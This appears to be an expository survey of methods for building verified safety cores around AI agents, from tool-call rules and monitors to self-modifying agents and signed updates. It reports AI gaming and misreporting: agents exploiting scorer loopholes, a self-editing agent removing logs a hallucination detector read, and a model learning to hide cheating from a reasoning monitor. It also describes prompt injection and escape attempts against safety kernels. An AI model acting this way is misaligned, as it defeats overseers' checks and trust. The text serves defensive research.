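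Others doubt that the models can be good enough even in principle. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who warns that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physics is next revised. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety as a research priority, but says that world models with formal guarantees are still challenging to build.

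Proponents reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee covers a range of possible worlds. Ammann wants monitors that check during a run whether observations still fit the model. For inspections, Tegmark and Omohundro propose sensors that erase a device's cryptographic keys when they detect tampering, though they list provable tamper detection as an unsolved problem.

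Designers can also choose a rule that avoids the difficult prediction. A DNA synthesiser could accept only sequences with a digital signature from an approved laboratory, and checking a signature requires no knowledge of biology. But the laboratory then has to judge which sequences are harmful, and the proof of the signature check does not cover that judgement.

Dickson's objection is strong for harms to people's health or to society, where the models are poor. It is much weaker for software, where engineers can verify the actual instructions against a detailed model of the processor.

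A different objection comes from the theory of computation. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that no algorithm can decide, for every possible system, whether it is safe. This matters less for a fixed system than it seems to, because engineers can still verify one particular system, as Gumbau Mezquita accepts, and can refuse to run any system that comes without a proof.

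### Rules for tool calls

Most agents in use today have no world model or proof of safety. Their designers rely on narrower rules that a program can check before each tool call.

AgentSpec, by Haoyu Wang and colleagues (2025), is a language for such rules. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For the clinic, the trigger could be a request to move an appointment. The condition could be that the new date is more than 14 days after the old one, and the response could be to ask a receptionist. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that AgentSpec prevented unsafe actions in over 90 per cent of test cases with code-writing agents.

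Progent, by Tianneng Shi and colleagues (2025), works more like a table of permissions. It lists the tools an agent may use and the arguments it may give them, and blocks everything else. Progent cut the success rate of attacks from about 40 per cent to about 2 per cent on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in the emails and web pages an agent reads.

Permissions alone can't distinguish a text message that the receptionist asked for from one that a stranger's email asked for. CaMeL, by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), keeps track of where data came from. Suppose the receptionist asks the agent to move a patient to the date in her email and text her a confirmation:

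1. One model reads the receptionist's request, but not the email, and writes a short program to carry it out.
2. A second model, which has no tools, extracts the date from the email.
3. An interpreter runs the program and labels every value with its source and with who may see it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these labels against the clinic's rules.

If the email contains a hidden instruction to send out the whole patient list, nothing happens, because the program has no step that sends it. At most, the email can supply a wrong date. CaMeL solved 77 per cent of the AgentDojo tasks with this protection, compared with 84 per cent for an unprotected system.

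Spending limits are easier to define, but the core has to account for all the spending. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) describes two agents that share a $100,000 budget. One requests $45,000 and the other $60,000. Each purchase fits the budget, but together they exceed it by $5,000. Sterling's design sends every request to a single component that tracks the total and approves a change only if all the invariants still hold. Sterling points out that the system will enforce a badly written invariant as strictly as a good one.

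Many organisations already have written policies, which several systems translate into logic. For example, "Verify the customer's identity before cancelling a booking" becomes a rule that an identity check must precede every cancellation. Agent-C uses an automatic solver to keep an agent's tool calls within such rules, and Bensalem and colleagues report that the agent broke none of them on a set of retail and airline tasks. SEVerA's contracts had a similar result. ShieldAgent extracts the rules from policy documents automatically, but it misses about one relevant rule in ten (its recall is 90.1 per cent).

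A translation can look correct and still fail. The clinic's policy might be "don't move urgent patients without asking a nurse", and the translation might check a database field called "urgent". If that field defaults to "no", the core will let the agent move every urgent patient whose letter nobody has read. The translation and the database field are both part of the trusted core.

### A harm that satisfies every rule

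Suppose the clinic uses all these methods. To make room for more patients, the agent moves a man's Thursday appointment to the following Thursday:

| Rule | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| Move only this clinic's appointments | Moved one of the clinic's own |
| Move nobody by more than 14 days | Moved him by 7 days |
| Take instructions only from staff | Followed the receptionist's request |
| Text patients only about their own appointments | Sent him only his new date |
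| Spend at most $20 a day on texts | Spent 5 cents |
| Ask a nurse before moving urgent patients | Found "no" in the "urgent" field |

The man takes tablets to prevent blood clots. They run out on Friday, and the doctor was going to renew the prescription at the appointment. He goes a week without them and has a stroke.

The clinic can add a rule about prescriptions to prevent this particular harm, but that wouldn't help a patient whose daughter can drive her to the clinic only this week. It might be better to let the agent offer a new time but move the appointment only if the patient accepts, because patients often know things that the core can't observe. The man might still accept without thinking about his tablets.

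### Penalties for side effects

Some researchers have tried to avoid listing harms by penalising an agent for any large change it makes beyond its task. The agent then maximises R − λD, where R is its reward for the task, D measures how far the world differs from some baseline, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

The choice of baseline matters a lot. Suppose an office agent earns 10 points for cancelling a mistaken order of 500 chairs and loses one point for every difference from the baseline.

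If the baseline is the world as it was when the agent started, other people's actions count as differences too. When a colleague books a meeting room, the agent can gain a point by cancelling the booking.

If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted, the booking carries no penalty, because the colleague would have made it anyway. But the chairs also arrive in that baseline, so after the agent earns its 10 points for cancelling the order, it can get one point back by ordering the chairs again.

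A third baseline is what would happen if the agent did nothing from this moment on. After the cancellation, doing nothing leaves the order cancelled, so the agent has no reason to reorder the chairs. In small simulated worlds, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues (2018) showed that the other two baselines can cause bad behaviour and found that this one avoided it. However, this baseline includes the delayed effects of the agent's earlier actions. If the agent schedules a program to delete old files tomorrow, the files will disappear even if it does nothing more. The penalty therefore has to count the deletion when the agent schedules it, which again requires a prediction.

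D itself is also hard to define, since nobody can list every difference between two worlds. Alexander Turner and colleagues instead measure how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve a set of other goals:

D = (1/n) Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|.

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the agent could achieve goal i after taking action a in state s, and n is the number of goals. Breaking a machine scores highly because the agent can no longer use it for anything. But moving the man's appointment barely changes what the agent can do, so it would score close to zero.

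A penalty also isn't an invariant, because a large enough reward can outweigh it. A core would have to keep D below a fixed limit. Ammann's thesis suggests such a limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. If a power grid has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a blackout tonight without the AI, the specification might let the AI add at most 1 in 10,000 to that chance. Doing nothing is a poor baseline when it is itself dangerous, as it is for a car halfway round a bend.

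### Layers with probabilities

Where no proof is available, designers can combine several checks and estimate how often each works. Bensalem and colleagues propose three layers, because the information needed for a complete check arrives at different times. In their example, a care-home robot has to visit rooms 12, 15 and 18. Before it sets off, the first layer checks the plan against the carer's instructions and the home's policies. The second checks the current surroundings and blocks the visit to room 15 because of a medical procedure there. The third controls the robot's movements as it drives.

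If each layer works with probability 0.99, the chance that all three work is at least 0.99 + 0.99 + 0.99 − 2 = 0.97, even if their failures are related. That still allows three failures in every 100 tasks. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a layer is much more reliable, failing less than once in 10,000 tasks, engineers would need about 30,000 independent trials without a failure. An agent's runs are often not independent, and conditions change after testing. Bensalem and colleagues list both as open problems.

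### Learned monitors

A *learned monitor* is a model that learns from examples to recognise danger, so nobody has to write a rule for it. Pro2Guard, for instance, estimates from past runs how likely an agent is to reach an unsafe state. If 200 earlier runs reached the agent's current situation and 30 of them went on to leak data, the estimated risk is 15 per cent, and the monitor can intervene before the leak.

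Such monitors can be effective. In 2025 Anthropic tested classifiers that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs for information about dangerous weapons. The classifiers cut the success rate of attempts to bypass the chatbot's safeguards from 86 to 4.4 per cent. In a public challenge soon afterwards, one participant found a single method that got past the classifiers on every question.

Other monitors examine the model's internal activity, for example by translating it into text. Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that such tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

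A core that contains a learned monitor isn't verified, because engineers can't prove that the monitor recognises harm without the definition of harm they were trying to avoid writing. They could prove only that its code does the arithmetic correctly. For recognising harm, they have an error rate measured on past examples, and that rate may rise when the agent changes, because a new version can cause harm in ways the examples don't include. When the untrusted component changes, the bound that Wan and colleagues proved stays the same only if the core's error rates do.

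A learned monitor can still add protection if its only power is to refuse actions that the verified rules would allow. Its mistakes can then only cause unnecessary refusals, because the rules still block everything they forbid.

Designers also have to be careful about using the monitor in training. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used one model to read another's written reasoning and flag plans to cheat on programming tasks. When they penalised the monitored model for the flagged reasoning, it learned to keep cheating without writing down its plans, and the monitor often missed the cheating.

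## Agents that rewrite themselves around a core they cannot change

An agent that can rewrite its own code may also remove the checks on it, perhaps only to save time. Anderson's three requirements for a reference monitor apply here almost unchanged: the agent must not be able to alter the check, every action that matters must go through it, and people must be able to analyse the whole check.

### A detector that lost its logs

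Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, describe a coding agent that improves by editing its own Python code. It starts with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. Each round has four steps:

1. The system picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. That agent reads the logs of its own test results and chooses a feature to add.
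3. It adds the feature to its own code.
4. The system tests the new version on programming tasks, and archives it if it still runs and can still edit code.

Over 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a set of repair jobs from real software projects, rose from 20 to 50 per cent. The agents could not change the language model they ran on or the procedure for choosing and archiving versions.

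Zhang and colleagues also tried using the process to reduce hallucination, in which a language model makes things up. *Masked Erosion* (So, Liu and Long, 2026) reports that the system removed the logging its hallucination detector relied on. A detector that reads a log finds nothing once the log is gone, even if its code is unchanged. Tamper-proofing therefore has to cover both the check and everything it reads.

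The agents ran in sandboxes with time limits, and Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of malicious behaviour. They suggested that later systems might include a part that the agent can't modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest.

### A fixed kernel and an editable genome

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research system with a core it cannot change, called the *kernel*. The kernel holds whatever would let the system change its own grade, such as the scoring programs, the hidden test data, the budget and the archive. The *genome* holds everything the system may change about itself, including its prompts, its tools and the procedure it uses to improve them. Agents work in sandboxes that don't contain the kernel's files.

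An edit to the genome takes effect only if it passes the kernel's gate, which has these rules:

- The edit changes at most 12 files, all in the genome, and leaves every byte of the kernel's files as it was.
- The score doesn't fall by more than 0.03 on either of two sets of tasks, one of which the system doesn't use for finding improvements.
- The new version costs at most 1.5 times as much to run.
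- If the score rises by more than 0.3, a person has to review the edit first, because so large a gain is suspicious.

In October 2026 the system improved on four published results in quantum information. But the gate has evaluated only one edit that the system derived from its own experience. That edit added four pieces of advice, such as "use the shipped checker". It raised the score on one set of tasks from 0.927 to 0.944 but doubled the cost, so the gate rejected it. All the discoveries came from the original genome, and the gate's ability to block harmful edits has hardly been tested.

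The scoring programs got a harder test. Agents couldn't alter them, but four times they found a way to score well without doing what Ganesan wanted:

- When the task was to build the smallest neural network that can add, an agent turned four of its weights into program constants, which the scorer didn't count.
- In a search for quantum codes, partial credit let an unconfirmed code outscore a confirmed one.
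- In a search for planets, agents reported glitches in which a star supposedly dimmed by 500 per cent or more.
- After Ganesan fixed that scorer, an agent noticed that dips seen only once or twice earned unlimited credit, and submitted 279 of them.

In two of these cases the agents' own reports described the loophole before Ganesan spotted it in the scores.

A fifth error was a bug in a scorer, not gaming. The Infinity Machine can also choose a problem and write the scorer itself. The kernel then tests the scorer on cases with known answers, and a second agent looks for wrong solutions that the scorer accepts. In one run, the problem was to find the shortest fixed list of compare-and-swap steps that sorts 31 inputs. The agent wrote the scoring range backwards, so a list of 186 steps scored 1, the record of 180 scored 0.455, and a new record of 179 would have scored 0.364.

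None of the checks caught this. The kernel confirmed that the scorer gave the expected values, but not that better solutions scored higher. The second agent read the range as its author intended. No agent found a shorter list, but the system would have treated one as a step backwards and never reported it. Ganesan had made the same mistake by hand on another task. A kernel can meet all three of Anderson's requirements and still contain an error like this, just as a reference monitor enforces a wrong entry in its table.

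### Programs whose types list their permissions

The Infinity Machine's gate evaluates whether an edit makes the agent better. L3M, the Amazon system that sorts tools by whether it can undo their effects, mostly avoids this evaluation. It lets an agent write new tools but gives those tools no new permissions.

A person first grants the agent permissions, such as access to one folder or to a list of websites, and L3M creates a token for each permission. Only L3M's own code can create tokens. Every operation that touches a file, the network or another program requires the matching token, so a tool without it has no way to express the request.

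Suppose an agent often has to collect the "TODO" notes that programmers leave in their code. Opening the files one by one uses up many calls to the language model, so the agent writes the search once, as a program in Lean. Before L3M offers this program as a tool, it makes three checks:

1. *The seal.* The file must be a single expression of a restricted form. L3M checks the form before processing the file, because processing Lean code can itself run code. It then checks that the program uses only approved building blocks and doesn't try to create a token.
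2. *The type.* The program has to list the kinds of access it uses, which here is only reading files. If it also fetched a web page without listing network access, it would fail Lean's type check.
3. *The surface.* L3M must allow programs to have the listed kinds of access, and the agent's own tokens must cover them.

The program then runs with tokens the agent already holds. It only reads files, so it needs no review. The agent can rewrite it any number of times, but no version that passes the checks can reach anything the agent couldn't already reach.

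Eisenach and colleagues proved several facts about these checks in Lean:

| Proved | Not covered by the proof |
|---|---|
| A file tool can't name a path outside the agent's folders | Links that lead elsewhere, which L3M checks at run time |
| An agent can't give itself permissions, or give a new agent more than its own | Permissions that a person grants later |
| L3M creates a token only for a permission the agent has | Forged tokens, which checks on L3M's source code are meant to prevent |
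| An admitted program directly names only approved building blocks | What those building blocks do, and the software that loads the program |
| By default, L3M reviews every tool whose effects it can neither undo nor limit | Whether the reviewer is right |

Each proof covers one check, and no theorem covers a whole session. Eisenach and colleagues argue, but do not prove, that the checks fit together. In particular, there is no proof that a malicious Lean file can't affect the computer while L3M is loading it. The trusted core also includes Lean's compiler, the Linux kernel and Git, so L3M as a whole is far from meeting Anderson's third requirement, even if its own checks are short.

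Eisenach and colleagues also discuss agents that improve L3M's own source code. A change that breaks a theorem won't build, but an agent can get around this by rewriting the theorem. They conclude that whoever optimises the code must not also control the specification.

### A separate process, and rules that only tighten

*The Unfireable Safety Kernel* (Dobrin and Chmiel, 2026) presents a design for any AI system that can reach the controls placed on it. AI agents got out of test environments in 2026, so the danger is real. The kernel runs as a separate process on the only route between the agent and its actions, which corresponds to Anderson's first two requirements. Dobrin and Chmiel add two requirements of their own. If the kernel fails or doesn't answer, the action doesn't happen, and the agent won't start without the kernel. The kernel also keeps a signed log that outsiders can check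 with the operator's key, so they could detect a kernel that had started approving everything.

Dobrin and Chmiel used software to verify one critical piece of the kernel, the function that must refuse whenever something goes wrong, rather than requiring the whole kernel to be small. They also wrote a program that tried to escape from a self-improving system made by their company, ARYA Labs. Of the program's 1,000 attempted self-modifications, 704 targeted the safety-critical core, and the kernel refused all 704. It refused another 300 after the operator had switched on the kill switch. This is good evidence that the kernel can stop this particular program, but it doesn't show what a more capable one could do, and the same company built the kernel, the system and the attacker. The kernel also can't stop an operator from signing a bad policy.

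In *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, Soni (2026) lets a system called Antahkarana tighten its own safety policy, but only a person can loosen it. The part that proposes changes can express only changes to policy rules, so it cannot edit the part that evaluates them. It must also predict each change's effect, and the system discards the proposal if the prediction is wrong.

In one demonstration, Antahkarana lowered its threshold for notifying a person from a risk score of 0.80 to 0.59. It could do this without asking because a lower threshold means more notifications, which tightens the policy. This rule works only if the system has the correct setting for which direction is tighter. If someone entered the direction backwards, as in the sorting task, the system could loosen its policy without asking. Tightening can also do harm where refusal isn't safe, such as halfway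 through the online shop's price conversion.

Soni checked the main rule, that no action happens without the core's approval, on all 291 states of a small model of the system. The checker also caught every model that Soni had broken on purpose, so it can detect unsafe models. A second model, with 72 states, covers the gate for changes to the system's abilities. In a run on real hardware, that gate let a small language model's accuracy rise from 20 to 70 per cent. It rejected one change that only made the language model more confident and another that made it less accurate. All of these tests are Soni's own, and the two checked models leave out the learned parts of the system.

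### How four safeguards became one

A gate that tests each new version can work as designed and still miss a loss of protection. So et al. studied this in agents that edit their own *harness* (the prompts, notes and rules around a fixed language model).

In their main set-up, an agent does jobs for a user in apps such as Amazon and Gmail, with notes that contain login details. In some tasks the notes include another user's working login, which the job never requires. The agent does harm if it uses that person's account. The harness starts with four safeguards:

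- Each note names its owner.
- The agent compares a noted login with the user's own before using it.
- After logging in, the agent checks whose account it is in.
- A general rule forbids using anyone else's login.

So and colleagues measured the harm for all 16 combinations of these safeguards and counted a harness as protected if it caused harm in at most 5 per cent of runs. With the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, either of the first two safeguards alone protected the harness, while the other two only reduced harm. They define a harness's *margin* as the smallest number of deletions that would leave it unprotected. The full harness has a margin of 2, because someone would have to delete both the owners' names and the comparison.

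Suppose an edit deletes the owners' names. The comparison still works, so the agent behaves almost as before, but the margin has fallen to 1. This is what So and colleagues call a *masked* deletion. On average, masked deletions caused new harm in 1.6 per cent of runs, compared with 42.2 per cent for deletions that left the harness unprotected. If harm occurs in 1.6 per cent of runs, a gate that tries four dangerous tasks would detect it with probability 1 − 0.984⁴, or about 6 per cent.

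They ran 411 improvement loops under ten gate rules, in this set-up and in a simulated server where the agent clears out old data and may delete something still in use. In 393 of the loops, each round proposed deleting one safeguard at random. In the other 18, a language model rewrote the harness freely. The table shows five of the gates in the login set-up, with six loops each:

| The gate accepts a new version if | Loops that ended unprotected | Average final margin | Harm with a weaker model |
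|---|---|---|---|
| It solves more tasks | 5 of 6 | 0.33 | 48% |
| It also causes no new harm in the test batch | 1 of 6 | 0.83 | 40% |
| It solves more tasks and causes little harm in 120 extra runs | None | 1.17 | 21% |
| It solves more tasks and stays protected after losing any one safeguard | None | 1.33 | 4% |
| Its improvement is statistically significant | None | 1.83 | 0.4% |

The first gate accepted about half of all safeguard deletions. In this set-up, deleting a safeguard barely changed how many tasks the agent solved, so whether the gate accepted a deletion was mostly chance. The significance test looks best because it accepts very little. It accepted a real improvement of 7.5 percentage points only 8 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent for the first gate.

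The significance test also fails when safeguards do reduce the agent's success at its tasks. On the simulated server, with only three steps allowed per task, the agent solved 30 per cent of the harmless tasks with all its safeguards and 100 per cent without them. The test then accepted 15 of 20 proposals to delete the most important safeguard, which required the agent to ask the owner before deleting data. Using more data made the problem worse, because the test could then detect smaller gains. When the safeguard lowered the success rate by 15 percentage points, all six loops stayed protected with 20 test tasks per decision, but all six lost protection with 40.

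The lost margin mattered when the model changed. In one loop, the gate checked every dangerous task in its batch and accepted three deletions in a row. With the final harness, DeepSeek misused a login in 2.5 per cent of runs, while a weaker model, Qwen3-30B, did so in 57.5 per cent. Qwen relied mainly on the owners' names to avoid harm. Across the final harnesses, it did harm in 2 of 200 runs when the names and at least one other safeguard remained, and in 89 of 200 without the names.

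Two stronger models stayed at or below 5 per cent with the same harness. Qwen solves only about 5 per cent of the ordinary tasks, so few operators would choose it for this job. Most of the loops planted deletions, so their results can be used to judge how gates respond to such edits, but not how often real systems make them.

So and colleagues tried an existing prompt optimiser, GEPA, three times. It kept every safety rule word for word, but in two of the three attempts it rewrote the notes to include an instruction to log in with the stored details. Qwen then misused logins in 2 of 40 runs with one version and 5 of 40 with the other, compared with none of 80 with the original harness.

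The simplest remedy was to freeze the safety text. In four of the loops with free rewriting, So and colleagues restored it after every edit. The final harnesses from these loops solved more ordinary tasks than those of any other group with free rewriting. They caused no harm with DeepSeek, and with Qwen they caused harm in 1.9 per cent of runs. On the simulated server, freezing only the rule about asking the owner kept all six loops protected but lowered success by 5 points.

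Freezing a rule makes it tamper-proof but doesn't ensure that it is always invoked, because the model still has to follow it. One of the four harnesses gained a tip outside the frozen text that advised against extra account checks. A login service outside the model would prevent this harm with any model by supplying only the current user's details.

### Why no gate can judge every edit

Better gates would help, but Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no automatic gate can always finish while accepting every real improvement and nothing else.

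No gate can accept every improvement and reject every other change. Suppose a good program outputs 1, a bad one outputs 0, and the current program is bad. If a perfect gate existed, someone could write a new version that runs the gate on its own code, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. The gate would be wrong either way, since it would accept a program that is no better or reject an improvement. A standard theorem about self-reference guarantees that such a program exists. The result still holds for a gate that makes random choices and may be wrong up to a third of the time. Keeping the gate secret only makes the program harder to find.

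This rules out only a perfect gate for all programs. A gate can easily avoid one kind of error, for instance by rejecting everything. If the proof system is sound, a gate that requires proof that each edit is an improvement never accepts a bad edit, but it misses infinitely many good ones.

Time limits make the problem solvable, because the gate can run each version and check the result. But the gate then measures only what happens within the limit. Moser and colleagues construct an example in which the first version of a program solves all ten of its tasks, but too slowly to meet the limit. Each update makes one task fast enough to count and breaks another. After five updates, the measured score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the program can solve given enough time has fallen from 10 to 5. They recommend occasionally repeating the test with a longer limit.

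Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, studies gates that classify edits as safe or unsafe from measured features. Let δₙ be the chance that the gate accepts an unsafe edit at step n, and tₙ the chance that it accepts a safe one. For the system to run indefinitely with limited total risk, the sum of all the δₙ must be finite. For it to keep improving, the sum of all the tₙ must be infinite. But if safe and unsafe edits overlap in their features, then

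tₙ ≤ C·δₙ^β,

where C and β are constants and β can be chosen anywhere in a range below 1. If δₙ shrinks like 1/n² or any other power of n that gives a finite sum, and the overlap meets a technical condition, this forces the sum of the tₙ to be finite too. The system eventually stops improving.

This theorem does not cover some risk schedules that shrink more slowly, but a second result covers them over any fixed number of steps. Suppose the gate scores each edit, and the scores of safe and unsafe edits follow two bell curves one standard deviation apart. If the gate is to accept only one edit on average out of a million unsafe ones, it must be so strict that it would accept only about 87 out of a million safe ones. A verifier that could prove half of the safe edits safe would accept 500,000 of them, with no risk of accepting an unsafe edit.

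Scrivens tried such a verifier on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The verifier accepts an edit only if the weights stay within a calculated distance of a version known to be safe. It accepted 35 per cent of the safe edits. The guarantee depends on estimates of how strongly the weights affect the model's behaviour. Someone also has to define "safe", which is hard for open-ended tasks.

### Limiting effects instead

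A core that limits effects doesn't have to decide whether an edit is good. L3M checks each action when the rewritten agent attempts it, rather than predicting what the agent will do, and whether an action has the right token is easy to check. The self-referring program that defeats any gate meant to judge edits perfectly doesn't defeat such a core, because both of its possible outputs have to pass the same check. If the check is exact, the risk also doesn't add up over a million edits. SEVerA's contracts still hold after retraining for the same reason.

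An agent restricted in this way can do less. In the Terminal-Bench test, L3M's agent solved about a third fewer tasks without a shell than with one, and letting it write its own tools raised its score by only about three percentage points. Even with a shell, it did worse than Anthropic's Claude Code, which used the same language model with every permission check switched off and solved 59.5 per cent of the tasks at least once. Part of that gap is probably because Eisenach and colleagues hadn't yet tuned L3M.

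Limiting what an agent can do doesn't prevent harm within its permissions or make it better at its work. An agent may follow every rule and still edit itself until it is useless. Designers therefore still need a gate to choose between versions, but the limits reduce the damage from the gate's errors. If the gate wrongly accepts an edit, the agent may do its job worse or misuse a permission it already had, but it gains no new permissions.

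## Changing the trusted core itself

A core that never changes keeps its bugs. In 2019 a researcher published a flaw in the start-up code of iPhones from the 4S to the X. Apple had put that code in read-only memory to prevent tampering, so it couldn't repair the flaw. An unchanging core also becomes outdated as the system it guards gains new abilities. If an AI agent starts paying bills, a core designed for files and web pages has no rule about payments.

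If the core can change, something has to approve each change. Let C₀, C₁, C₂ and so on be its successive versions, and call a version safe if it allows only what the specification allows. Every version is safe if two conditions hold:

1. C₀ is safe.
2. Whenever Cₙ is safe, the update process replaces it only with a safe Cₙ₊₁.

The second condition is harder to establish because the update process can have bugs too. Fixing them means changing the process, and a further process has to approve those changes. That process may also need changing, so designers have to stop the regress somewhere.

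One upgrade shows how the possible stopping points differ. Suppose a core controls agents through permissions, as L3M does, and its specification has two rules. Every action requires a permission that originally came from a person, and an agent may give a helper only permissions that it holds itself. Engineers now add a permission to spend up to a stated amount per day. In their first draft, an agent with permission to spend $100 a day can give a copy to each of ten helpers, who can then spend $1,000 a day between them without breaking either rule. Copying a permission to read a folder was harmless because ten helpers can see no more than one can, but each copy of a spending permission raises the total that can be spent.

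### Signed updates

The usual approach is to have people approve and sign updates to the core. A digital signature is a number computed from a file and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check it, and the check fails if someone has altered the file. In *secure boot*, a chip holds the manufacturer's public key, or a fingerprint of it, in memory that nobody can rewrite. The start-up code uses the key to check the next program, which checks the one after that, until the operating system is running. Nothing in this chain checks the chip itself or whoever holds the secret key, so both have to be trusted.

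The Update Framework, a design for software updaters, aims to keep machines as safe as possible even if someone steals signing keys. Its root file lists the current keys and how many of them must sign. If the threshold is three out of five, an attacker with two keys can't approve anything. If each key has a 1 per cent chance of theft in a year and the thefts are independent, the chance of losing three or more that year is about 1 in 100,000. The thefts may not be independent, though, since one fake email could fool several key holders.

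The keys can change too. A new root file takes effect only if enough of the old keys and enough of the new ones have signed it and its version number is exactly one higher than the current file's. A machine that has been off for years goes through every root file it missed, in order.

An old signature remains valid, so an attacker could offer a machine an earlier version of the core that has a known bug. To prevent this *rollback attack*, the updater records the highest version it has received and rejects anything lower. An attacker who controls the network could also hide new versions. To counter this, The Update Framework has a server regularly sign a short-lived statement of the latest version. If the statement expires and no new one arrives, the updater reports a problem. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls this by far the most controversial part of the design, because the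 threat is narrow.

Rollback protection also stops engineers from reinstalling the old version when a new one fails. They have to release the old code again under a higher version number.

The updater is part of the trusted core, and it can have bugs too. Cybersecurity Help's *Vulnerability identifier* describes a Go implementation of The Update Framework that checked for rollback incorrectly, so attackers could make machines install older software with known flaws.

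A signature shows who approved a file but not whether the file is correct. In 2019 attackers got into the system SolarWinds used to build its software. The next year SolarWinds signed updates the attackers had altered, as usual, and as many as 18,000 customers installed them.

For the spending permission, at least three of the five signers would have to read the code and approve it. If they all overlook the ten copies, every machine installs the flaw. Signatures also don't limit what a new core may do, so the signers could approve one that removes every restriction. Agents must not have access to the signing keys, and they should not write the only summary the signers read.

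### Milawa's chain of provers

Another option is to have the old core demand a proof about the new one. Jared Davis built a theorem prover, Milawa, that does this. It starts with a simple proof checker, A, that accepts a proof only if every step follows one of a few basic rules. Such proofs are very long. A second checker, B, also accepts some shortcuts, for example rearranging a chain of "or"s in a single step. Before Milawa switches to B, A must check a proof of this statement:

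for every d and φ, if B accepts d as a proof of φ, then some e exists that A accepts as a proof of φ.

The proof shows how to expand each of B's shortcuts into A's basic steps. The expansion could be enormous, but nobody has to carry it out. B then checks a proof of the same kind of statement about C, and so on through eleven levels. The last prover can split a problem into cases, simplify formulas and use induction. Davis used it to find the proofs for the earlier levels, which is harmless because the simpler checkers check those proofs.

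The method works because the specification stays the same. Every level accepts the same theorems, so a later level is more convenient but adds no new axioms. The checkers are also programs in the language that Milawa reasons about, so the claim about B can be stated exactly.

As *Metamath Zero* (2019) points out, a prover that proves itself correct is giving a kind of circular proof. If A's logic were inconsistent, A would accept a proof of anything, including a false claim about B. Davis and Magnus Myreen therefore used a separate prover, HOL4. Davis and Myreen (2015), in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, describe three steps:

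1. They defined Milawa's logic in HOL4 and proved that it is sound.
2. They proved that Milawa's kernel, 1,700 lines of Lisp, follows that logic.
3. They combined this with a proof about Jitawa, the program that runs the Lisp code.

*Verification of Milawa down to Machine Code* (Myreen, 2019) gives Jitawa's size as about 7,000 processor instructions. Its final theorem is that Milawa never reports a false statement as proved when it runs on Jitawa.

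That theorem assumes that HOL4 and its logic are sound, that the model of the processor is accurate, and that the hardware works. *A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover* (Davis, 2009) lists three conditions for trusting a computer-checked proof: protection against computer errors, confidence in the logic, and a sound program. Milawa's chain of checkers addresses only the soundness of the program.

A core that worked like Milawa would require a proof that the version with the spending permission obeys the two old rules. This would catch many bugs, such as a forgotten check that lets an agent pay without any permission. But engineers could also give this proof for the draft with the copying flaw, because copying breaks neither rule. Milawa's own standard is stricter, since a new checker may accept only what the old one could. Under that standard, the core could never start allowing something it used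 to forbid.

### Löb's theorem and self-trust

Milawa's first checker only has to prove that B's theorems are also its own. It doesn't have to prove that those theorems are true. An agent that builds its own successors has to show that a successor's actions will be safe, which takes more than showing that the successor will have proofs of their safety.

Let T be a formal theory that includes ordinary arithmetic, and let □φ mean "T proves φ". Martin Löb proved in 1955 that

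if T proves (□φ ⇒ φ), then T proves φ.

So T can prove "if I can prove φ, then φ is true" only when it can already prove φ. The argument uses a sentence ψ that refers to itself:

1. Choose ψ so that T proves that ψ is equivalent to "□ψ ⇒ φ". Gödel's methods guarantee that such a sentence exists.
2. If T proves ψ, then T also proves □ψ, and the two together give φ. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so T proves □ψ ⇒ □φ.
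3. Suppose T proves □φ ⇒ φ. Then T proves □ψ ⇒ φ, which is equivalent to ψ.
4. So T proves ψ and therefore □ψ, and from □ψ ⇒ φ it follows that T proves φ.

If φ is "0 = 1", this gives Gödel's result that a consistent T can't prove its own consistency.

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, 2013) applies Löb's theorem to self-modifying agents. An agent *tiles* if it approves successors similar to itself, which approve similar successors in turn. Suppose an agent acts only after proving in T that the action is safe, and it considers building a faster successor that follows the same rule. By reading the successor's code, the agent can prove that the successor will take action b only if T proves "b is safe". To conclude that b is safe, the agent must also prove in T that if T proves "b is safe", then b is safe. By Löb's theorem,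 T proves this only if T already proves that b is safe. The agent would therefore have to prove in advance that each of the successor's possible actions is safe, which defeats much of the purpose of building a successor. LessWrong's *tiling agents* defines the Löbian obstacle as this inability to establish trust.

One remedy is to give each successor a weaker theory. Let T₀ be arithmetic, let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, and so on. An agent that uses T₃ can approve a successor that uses T₂. After three upgrades the agent uses T₀ and can't approve another in this way. Starting with T₁₀₀ allows a hundred upgrades, but each one weakens the agent's reasoning.

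Another remedy uses a theory that includes a number of levels, κ, without fixing its value. The agent relies on proofs at level κ − 1, and because κ is not fixed, a successor can use the same theory as its parent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff thought that techniques like this avoid the obstacle but only partly explain how an agent could reasonably trust its own reasoning. Their extension to agents that reason with probabilities was crude, and they left open how such agents should choose their actions.

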